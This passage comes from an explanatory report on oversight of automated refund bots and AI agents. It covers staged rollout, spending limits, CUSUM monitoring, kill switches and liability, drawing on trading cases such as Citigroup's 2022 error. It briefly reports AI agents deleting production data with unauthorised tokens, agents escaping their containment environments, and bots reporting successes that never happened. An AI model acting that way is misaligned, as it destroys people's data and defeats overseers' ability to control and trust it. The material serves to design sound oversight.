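Much of this also applies to other businesses. A retailer can cap total refunds for each customer, each store and the whole firm, counting refunds from every channel, and set an expiry date for any temporary increase. It can also set its own limits instead of accepting the defaults of a payment company or bot vendor. FINRA criticises brokers for the comparable practice of letting an exchange set their thresholds.

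Duplicate refunds are easier to identify than duplicate share orders. A refund has a return number, so a second refund with the same number is a repeat. A broker can only guess that a repeated order is a mistake, because a customer may have good reason to place the same order twice.

Prices are harder to check. A broker can compare an order with the best prices on offer, the last sale or the previous day's closing price, and FINRA recommends having a substitute ready in case one is missing. Few business decisions have such a reference. A refund shouldn't exceed the price the customer paid, but a bot can stay within that limit and still refund someone who doesn't deserve the money. When a bot orders inventory, the retailer can compare the quantity with recent sales. An order for 500 kettles looks excessive for a store that sells 20 a day, unless a promotion starts tomorrow. A $15 voucher for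 a customer who waited too long on the phone has no reference, so only a limit on the number and total value of vouchers would restrain the bot.

Mistakes are also harder to undo. Knight Capital could sell the shares it had bought by accident, though at a loss, because the market had buyers. A retailer that has paid 10,000 wrong refunds would have to ask each customer to return the money.

An annual review suits rules and thresholds that rarely change. But a retailer might change its agent's model, instructions or tools every few weeks, and any of these changes can alter how the agent behaves. The retailer would do better to repeat the tests after each change and have a named manager approve the results.

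### Granting authority in steps

A firm can limit the harm a bad bot can do by giving it authority gradually. The firm first tests the bot on past cases, then runs it in shadow mode, on live data but without carrying out its decisions. The bot then handles a small random share of real cases, and the firm increases that share if the results are good.

| Stage | Refunds the bot decides and pays per day | Daily loss if 10 per cent are wrong | Problems the stage can miss |
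|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 0 | $0 | New kinds of request |
| Shadow mode | 0 | $0 | Lost confirmations and customers' reactions |
| 1 per cent of cases | 200 | $800 | Rare requests and overload |
| 10 per cent | 2,000 | $8,000 | Overload at full volume |
| All cases | 20,000 | $80,000 | |

For a replay, the retailer gives the bot last month's requests and compares its decisions with those of the clerks. The bot must see the records as they stood at the time. Today's records show that the customers have already received their refunds, so a bot that read them would refuse nearly everything. When the bot and a clerk disagree, either may be wrong, so somebody has to examine a sample of the disagreements.

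Shadow mode, which records a bot's decisions without carrying them out, adds current requests and data. It is easy to set up for a script but harder for an agent, which needs a reply from each tool before it chooses its next step. The test software has to invent these replies, such as a confirmation for a refund that never happened, and the agent's later steps are only as realistic as the replies. Replit built a related safeguard after its programming agent deleted a customer's production data in 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that the company added a mode in which the agent can plan but not change the live code, and automatically separated development databases from production ones.

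Some simple statistics show how many cases a stage needs. If a bot's error rate is *p* and its errors are independent, the chance of no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives roughly:

*n* = 3/*p*

The retailer therefore needs about 600 refunds in a row without an error to be reasonably sure that the error rate is below 0.5 per cent. At 200 refunds a day, that takes three days, and clerks can check every case by hand.

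Correlated errors weaken this evidence. If one request in 2,000 involves a recalled product, there is about a 74 per cent chance that none of the 600 requests does, so the bot could mishandle every recall and still pass. The retailer should add such cases to the replay. It should also choose the live cases at random, because clerks might otherwise send the bot the easy ones.

Some errors take longer than three days to appear. A customer may complain two weeks after the bot wrongly refuses a refund, so the retailer should wait that long before increasing the share. The gateway should enforce the share and the limits at each stage. A new model should go back through replay and shadow mode before it takes over the old one's authority.

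### Guidance for agents

Singapore has the most prominent government guidance written specifically for agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority launched a framework for companies on 22 January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* (2026) notes that companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

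The framework calls for each organisation to restrict an agent's autonomy, tools and access to other systems. Mondaq's *Singapore's framework for agentic AI systems* gives the example of a fixed procedure for the agent to follow. A refund agent might have to look up the return, confirm the warehouse scan and read the price paid before it could request a payment. The retailer would lose some of the flexibility it bought the agent for, but refunds need little flexibility.

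The framework also calls for human approval at certain checkpoints. Computer Weekly reports that the authority is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well before. An update on 20 May 2026 added case studies and advice on automation bias, systems with several agents, and agents bought from other companies, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

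In December 2025, OWASP, a software security non-profit, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The risks it lists include tool misuse, abuse of identities and privileges, and failures that spread from one agent to others. The list is mainly about security, so it is more useful for finding ways a limit could be bypassed than for deciding how high to set it.

Both documents apply to the deletion at PocketOS. A fixed procedure could have required the agent to stop when its credentials did not match. Separate permissions for each agent would have helped less, because the agent used a token that PocketOS had created for something else. OWASP calls this privilege abuse, and the remedy is to limit what the token can do and control where the company stores it.

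The Market Access Rule is stricter than Singapore's framework because it is compulsory and requires automatic rejection of orders that would push the total over a set limit. The framework relies more on people to approve significant actions. An automatic limit is better suited to thousands of small refunds, because a clerk who approves $49 refunds one by one has no reason to stop at the 103rd and is likely to pay less attention as the approvals pile up.

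### Delays and wrongly blocked actions

Every check takes time. That delay is a serious problem in trading, and Markets Media describes hedge funds trying to make their checks exhaustive without losing speed. It is less of a problem for refunds, since the extra second and a half in Pan and Hou's test would hardly matter to a customer who has waited three days for a parcel to reach the warehouse.

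Human review costs more. It pays for itself only if:

error rate × loss per error > cost of the review

A three-minute review by a clerk earning $20 an hour costs $1. If the bot gets 0.5 per cent of refunds wrong, each error loses the full amount and the clerk catches every error, review is worthwhile only for refunds above $200. Reviewing a $50 refund would prevent an average loss of only 25 cents. The $50 limit makes sense if the error rate is 2 per cent. If clerks miss half the errors, the break-even amount doubles. A firm can therefore often raise its limit on single actions, as long as it keeps the cumulative limits that protect it when the error rate jumps.

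False alarms add to the work and delay refunds. Pan and Hou's checks wrongly held 1.8 per cent of changes in their system. If the retailer's checks wrongly held refunds at the same rate, about 370 customers a day would wait longer for money the retailer owes them.

Cumulative limits can hold up many valid refunds on the busiest days. After Christmas, returns might triple to 300 per store. With a limit of $5,000, the gateway would pay 125 refunds of $40 and hold the other 175, even if all of them were valid. Across 200 stores, clerks would need 1,750 hours to review the 35,000 held refunds.

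The retailer could plan for Christmas by raising the limit to $15,000 per store for two weeks and having the gateway restore the old limit automatically. During those two weeks, a runaway bot at one store could pay out three times as much in a day as it could under the old limit.

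## Noticing, stopping and repairing a failure

A bot can lose money while staying within every limit. If a faulty rule costs the retailer $3,333 an hour and no store reaches its daily limit, the loss continues until somebody notices and stops the bot.

### What a sample can show

The obvious way to notice errors is to have clerks check some of the bot's decisions. As in the trial of a new bot, if the error rate is 0.5 per cent, clerks would need to check 598 randomly chosen cases to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error. At two minutes each, that takes about 20 hours. If the clerks miss half of the errors instead of recognizing them all, they would need to check 1,197 cases, which takes about 40 hours.

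If the error rate jumps to 10 per cent, a clerk needs to check only 29 cases to detect the jump with the same confidence. But a clerk who checks 100 refunds spread evenly over 24 hours sees one every 14 minutes, so checking 29 takes about seven hours. The retailer loses $23,000 in that time. A single error is also weak evidence of a jump, because a sample of 100 contains at least one error on about 39 per cent of ordinary days.

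Sampling is therefore a slow way to detect a failure. It is more useful for measuring the ordinary error rate and finding faults that nobody thought to monitor. The retailer can check a larger share of the refunds where mistakes are costly, such as those above $200, as long as it corrects for this when estimating the overall error rate.

### Approving by habit

If a person approves every action in advance, every action gets checked, not just a sample, but people soon approve almost everything. Users of Claude Code accept 97 per cent of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so this alone doesn't prove carelessness. In a more telling controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous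 command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

A classifier, a model that labels commands safe or dangerous, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with this classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also weren't working on their own code and had less to lose than real users. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

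Poorly worded approval requests make the problem worse. The 2026 study *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effect. A clerk who sees "approve refund request 8841" has the same difficulty, and would be much less likely to approve "Refund $2,400 to a customer who paid $24" by mistake.

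Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 per cent of single actions. A retailer might therefore get more careful review by asking a manager to approve one plan for refunding 400 recalled kettles than by requesting approval for each refund. However, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites evidence that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. The gateway would have to block any refund that doesn't match the approved list of customers and amounts.

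People who check can still miss errors. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the researchers planted a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the solution was correct at 4 or 5 out of 5.

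Participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test in 65 of the 71 cases, so missed defects were rarely due to inactivity, but they often checked the wrong thing. In one task, the program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could expose the defect, but in five of those they didn't recognize what it meant.

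In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the researchers treat the result as suggestive. A retailer could test its own clerks by slipping known errors into their review queue. If the clerks catch eight out of 20, the retailer knows roughly how much to trust the rest of their reviews.

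Supervision helps in some settings. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative web pages in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But they were watching one agent do one task, and some missed actions because the screen changed too quickly.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a trader in London at Citigroup Global Markets Limited, Citigroup's trading company there, overrode hundreds of warnings with a single click, and the bank sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority both investigated, and each describes the events in its own *Final Notice* (2024).

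The trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million to offset part of a client's trade. A tool for building such baskets was unavailable, so at 8:54 a.m. the trader entered the order directly into the bank's order system. The system accepted either a dollar value or a number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. At more than $7,600 a unit, the basket came to $444 billion across 349 stocks.

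The trader then checked one field that normally showed the basket's value. The price feed for that field was down, so the system had substituted a price of −1. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected number. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

At 8:56 a window opened with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Most were soft blocks, and the trader overrode them all at once. One soft block covered the value of the whole basket, but without the price feed its message was only "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found", and it was at the bottom of the list. A final window showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

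Several automatic controls worked in part. Hard blocks on single stocks had already removed 58 orders worth $248 billion. The trading system rejected seven more and began selling the remaining 284, worth $189 billion, in small pieces, a process planned to last all day. During the selling, other controls suspended 242 of these orders. One suspended an order once the stock's price had moved by 15 per cent. Staff had raised that threshold from 5 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic unsettled markets, and had not reviewed it since.

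The human monitors did worse. The team that watched the bank's own orders was on scheduled leave and had handed over at 8:48 to a desk that normally watched clients' orders. Within six seconds, the system sent that desk 284 alerts about large orders. The desk called trading desks and checked newswires to find out why the market was falling, but did not escalate the alerts. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team raised the problem by email at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the selling ended.

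The trader found the mistake at 9:07 after opening a screen that showed the desk's total position. The trader expected to see $1.075 billion of holdings but saw a short position of $800 million that was growing quickly. Cancelling the order took several attempts and succeeded at 9:10:30. About a quarter of the selling time came after the trader opened that screen.

An index of European shares fell just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the start, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, each after a 30 per cent discount for settling. The PRA considered the failings more serious because it had repeatedly criticized the firm's trading controls since 2018.

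At Citigroup's London desk, blocks on single orders removed more than half of an erroneous basket but still let through thousands of times the intended amount. A hard block on the basket's total value would have cancelled all of it. The New York desk had had such a block since 2013, and London got one 11 days after the accident. A person made the initial error, not a bot, but a retailer could make the same mistake of limiting single orders without limiting their total.

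### Watching totals

The screen that alerted the trader showed a single total, which was more useful than 711 warnings about its parts. A retailer can monitor its bots the same way, using quantities that matter to the business.

| Quantity | Fault it can reveal | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds paid per hour | A replayed stream or a loop | Also rises after Christmas |
| Share of requests approved | A rule that approves too much | Stays normal when the bot repeats valid refunds |
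| Refunds paid against parcels scanned | Duplicate refunds | Late scans create false gaps |
| Share of decisions later reversed | Wrong refusals and wrong amounts | Complaints take days or weeks |
| Stock ordered against stock sold | Miscounts, such as the unrecognized drinks cans | Promotions change the normal ratio |

No single measure is enough. The approval share avoids false alarms at Christmas, when requests and refunds rise together, but it doesn't reveal a replay. The hourly count does, but it has to be adjusted for the season. A sudden fall in refunds matters too, because a bot that pays none for an hour has probably lost its data stream.

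The figures used to monitor the bot should come from the payment company and the warehouse, not from the bot's reports, since a bot may report a success that never happened. Each alert also needs a rank. After a loss of $2.7 million in 2018, Citigroup found that its monitoring screen did not order alerts by size, so staff worked through them one after another.

### A running sum for small faults

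Some faults raise a total only slightly. Suppose the bot normally pays 750 refunds an hour, after adjusting for the time of day, with a standard deviation of 40. A faulty rule makes it approve nearly every request, and the average rises to 830. An alarm set at 870, three standard deviations above normal, would not go off in most of those hours.

A running sum, known to statisticians as a CUSUM, adds up the small excesses. After each hour, the monitor calculates:

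*S* = max(0, previous *S* + observation − allowance)

The allowance is slightly above the normal level, so ordinary hours pull *S* back towards zero. The zero in the formula keeps *S* from going negative on a quiet night and hiding a fault the next morning. An alarm goes off when *S* exceeds a set level, which the statistics software company JMP calls the decision interval. In this example, the allowance is 770, the alarm level is 160, and the fault begins in hour 5.

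| Hour | Refunds | Refunds − 770 | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 742 | −28 | 0 |
| 2 | 795 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 731 | −39 | 0 |
| 4 | 760 | −10 | 0 |
| 5 | 828 | 58 | 58 |
| 6 | 805 | 35 | 93 |
| 7 | 861 | 91 | 184 |

The alarm goes off at the end of hour 7, although no hour reached 870.

A lower alarm level finds faults sooner but causes more false alarms. Documentation from SAS, another statistics software company, describes choosing the settings by their average run length, which is the expected number of observations before an alarm. It should be long while everything is normal and short after a change. If hourly totals follow a bell curve and are independent, the averages are roughly:

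| Alarm | Time between false alarms | Time to detect 80 extra refunds an hour | Time to detect 40 extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running sum above 80 | 39 hours | 2 hours | 4.4 hours |
| Running sum above 160 | 14 days | 3.3 hours | 8.4 hours |
| Running sum above 200 | 39 days | 4 hours | 10.4 hours |
| Any single hour above 870 | 31 days | 6.3 hours | 44 hours |

At $40 per refund, the fault costs $3,200 an hour. Raising the alarm level from 160 to 200 adds about $2,100 to the loss from each such fault and prevents about 17 false alarms a year. If the retailer expects two such faults a year, the higher level saves money when each false alarm costs more than about $250.

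False alarms will come more often than the table suggests, because real hours are not independent and one busy hour on a Saturday is likely to be followed by another. The retailer should test its settings on last year's records before relying on them. Large faults, such as a bot repeating thousands of refunds, need a faster check that applies a threshold to each minute instead of a sum that the monitor updates hourly.

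An alarm is useful only if it leads to action, as Knight Capital's 97 unread emails showed. A firm can therefore connect its monitors to a business circuit breaker, which pauses the bot when a quantity such as refunds paid crosses a threshold. The retailer could have the monitor call the manager on duty when *S* passes 160 and pause the bot when *S* passes 400. Anthropic uses a simple breaker in Claude Code, which goes back to prompting the user after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

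### Stopping the bot

EU rules on algorithmic trading offer a detailed model for a stop control. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, requires an investment firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order, which it needs to stop one faulty program without stopping all the others.

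The rule does not require one red button. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, accepts a combination of switches and procedures across several systems, as long as a single decision is enough to withdraw all orders or any subset. For the refund bot, that decision would start six steps:

1. **Trigger.** A monitor crosses its threshold, or an employee on duty orders a stop. The employee doesn't need to know the cause or ask permission.
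2. **Block.** The gateway refuses all new refunds from the bot.
3. **Revoke.** Staff withdraw the bot's keys, in case it can reach the payment service by another route.
4. **Cancel.** Staff remove the bot's waiting refunds, scheduled jobs and retries from every queue.
5. **Settle.** Staff find out what happened to each half-finished refund.
6. **Fall back.** Clerks take over the most urgent cases.

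The block comes first because it is applied at one point and takes effect immediately. Withdrawing keys can take longer because some services keep accepting a temporary token until it expires. If an agent has started sub-agents, staff must stop those too. None of these steps should depend on the agent's cooperation. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes several tests that year in which agents escaped the closed environments that AI companies had built to contain them.

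When the gateway closes, some refund requests have not been sent, some have been confirmed, and some were sent but got no reply. Staff can drop the unsent requests and record the confirmed ones. For the rest, they look up each request's idempotency key at the payment service and pay nothing until they know whether the refund went through. They need a separate read-only credential for this, because the third step disabled the bot's own.

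When a bot is stopped, the staff who take over can usually handle far fewer requests than it did. If each request takes a clerk three minutes, 833 requests an hour would keep 42 clerks busy. A retailer that has kept only ten clerks can decide 200 an hour, so it should settle in advance which customers come first and what to tell the others.

RTS 6 has further rules that a retailer could copy. A trading system must shut off automatically after a preset number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. A refund bot could likewise stop after a third payment on one return. Monitoring systems must produce alerts within five seconds of an event, and both the trader in charge and an independent risk team must watch the trading. Firms must also periodically test how staff reach one another outside trading hours, which would be useful to any firm whose refund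 bot runs all weekend.

### When stopping does harm

Cancelling orders doesn't undo completed trades. A trader who has bought shares and planned to sell matching ones is left holding the purchase without the offsetting sale, and the loss can grow while everything is switched off. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading, and to have other ways of managing the remaining positions.

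The safe state, meaning the condition in which a stop should leave things, differs between bots. A refund bot can hold its cases, because a customer can usually wait a day. If a firm stops the bot that adds cloud servers, it should keep the current servers running, or the website may fail under ordinary traffic. A safe state is harder to choose for a bot that checks payments for fraud, because accepting every payment lets fraud through and refusing every payment stops sales. The shop might accept small payments and hold large ones.

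Stopping only part of a bot's work often does less harm. If a fault affects refunds for late parcels, the gateway can block those and let other refunds continue. But staff rarely know the extent of a fault in the first few minutes, so they should stop everything the bot does and then release the parts they have checked. Knight Capital's engineers instead left the router running while they looked for the cause.

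A manager also has to decide whether to act on an uncertain alarm. Suppose a pause costs $500 an hour in complaints and overtime, and a real fault costs $3,200 an hour. Pausing is worthwhile if:

chance that the fault is real > 500/3,200 ≈ 16 per cent

The manager should therefore pause the bot even when the alarm is probably false. This is easier if the firm has said beforehand that it won't blame anyone for an unnecessary stop.

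### Finding what went wrong

Before the retailer can repair the damage, it has to know which refunds were wrong. For each action, the log should contain:

- the return number and the values the bot read, with the version of each record
- the version of the rule, or of the model and its instructions
- the exact request, its idempotency key and the reply
- the key the bot used, and the name of anyone who approved the action

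RTS 6 also requires trading firms to record every material change to their software, including when it happened, what it was, who made it and who approved it. Staff can match such a record to the log of actions to find everything a faulty version did.

Suppose the faulty refund rule went live at 2 p.m. and staff stopped the bot at 6 p.m. The bot made about 3,330 decisions in those four hours, and about 330 of them were wrong. If the log records only the time and the amount, clerks have to review all 3,330, which takes 167 hours at three minutes each. If the log also records the inputs, an engineer can run the corrected rule on them and pick out the decisions that change, which take about 17 hours to review.

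This works less well for an agent, because its answers vary from run to run. A different answer is a reason to look at a case, but it doesn't prove an error. In trading, regulators now expect more than a log. ESMA expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, according to the law firm Linklaters' summary of ESMA's briefing for national supervisors (ESMA, 2026).

### Reversing the damage

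A database can often cancel an unfinished change, but a completed payment to a customer needs a compensating action, a new step that offsets the first. Compensating actions vary in difficulty and in how fully they offset the original.

| Wrong action | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Refund not yet sent to the bank | Cancel it | Nothing |
| Refund already paid | Ask the customer to return the money | Refusals, and the cost of asking |
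| 500 kettles ordered instead of 20 | Cancel the order, or send 480 back | Delivery and handling charges |
| Price far too low | Correct it | The sales already made |
| Deleted customer records | Restore a backup | Everything newer than the backup |
| Private data sent to the wrong customer | Ask for its deletion | The disclosure |

The retailer should put its strictest checks on the actions at the bottom of this table, since repair will help least there.

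Reversals are also thousands of small actions, so they can go wrong in the same ways. If a bot's list of 330 refunds to recover includes 30 that were correct, it will demand money from 30 customers who were entitled to it. Clerks should check a sample of the list first, and each reversal needs its own idempotency key and limit. The faulty agent should not do the repairs. A DevOps engineer whom TechTarget interviewed warned that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse by taking further actions based on it.

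Sometimes leaving a mistake alone costs less than fixing it. The 330 wrong refunds cost about $13,200. Recovering a quarter of that would bring in $3,300, but the retailer might lose more than this in goodwill. But the retailer owes money to customers who were wrongly refused refunds, and it should pay them without waiting for complaints.

### A tested restart

Before the bot restarts, engineers should run the corrected version on the logged cases that failed and on a sample of those that went well, to check that the repair works and hasn't broken something else. The bot can then return in the same stages as a new bot, first in shadow mode and then on a small share of live cases. A named employee, rather than a timer, should turn it back on.

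Requests that build up during a pause create a second risk. If the pause lasted four hours and clerks handled none of the requests, about 3,330 are waiting. A bot that takes two seconds per request can decide 1,800 an hour, but 833 new ones arrive in that time, so it needs almost three and a half hours to catch up. During this period its hourly totals will be far above normal and will set off the alarms, which staff may be tempted to switch off. It is safer to raise the alarm thresholds temporarily, with an automatic expiry like that of the refund limits at Christmas. Citigroup's 15 per cent threshold began as a temporary response in 2020 and was still there two years later.

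Firms should practise the whole procedure. RTS 6 requires them, once a year, to test their shutdown and recovery arrangements and to check that their systems can withstand twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. The test should follow an action through every system it touches. Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time, which the PRA considered insufficient because it could miss gaps between them. A retailer could stop its refund bot for ten minutes on a quiet morning and measure how long it takes for the last payment to leave. The exposure formula should use that measured time because a guess is likely to be too short.

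### Who answers for a bot

Someone has to be responsible for each of these tasks. A firm should keep a list of its bots, with each bot's owner, deputy, keys, limits, and the date of its last stop test. The owner approves changes and answers alarms, and needs the authority to stop the bot even if sales fall. The deputy is as important as the owner. At Citigroup, the handover on the morning of the accident was planned, but the desk that took over did not usually monitor suspensions of internal orders.

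Under RTS 6, an investment firm remains fully responsible for trading software it buys or outsources, and must know enough about the software to comply with the rules. A person chosen by senior management must authorize each new algorithm and each substantial update.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal applied a similar principle to a chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). A customer had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died, and it told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on another page of its website, did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal rejected this argument. It held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to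 make the chatbot accurate, and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The tribunal hears small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, so the case is a weak precedent. It also concerned wrong information, not an unauthorized payment. But the sum was for one customer, and if a bot gave the same answer to 1,000 people who each lost as much, the airline would owe C$650,000.

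The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for uses it classes as high-risk, such as judging people's creditworthiness or selecting job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, guard against automation bias, override decisions and stop the systems. Companies that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the systems, suspend any that present a serious risk, and keep logs for at least six months.

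These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A retailer's bot that refunds or reorders kettles would normally fall outside the high-risk rules, but one that decides which customers may pay by instalments could fall within them.
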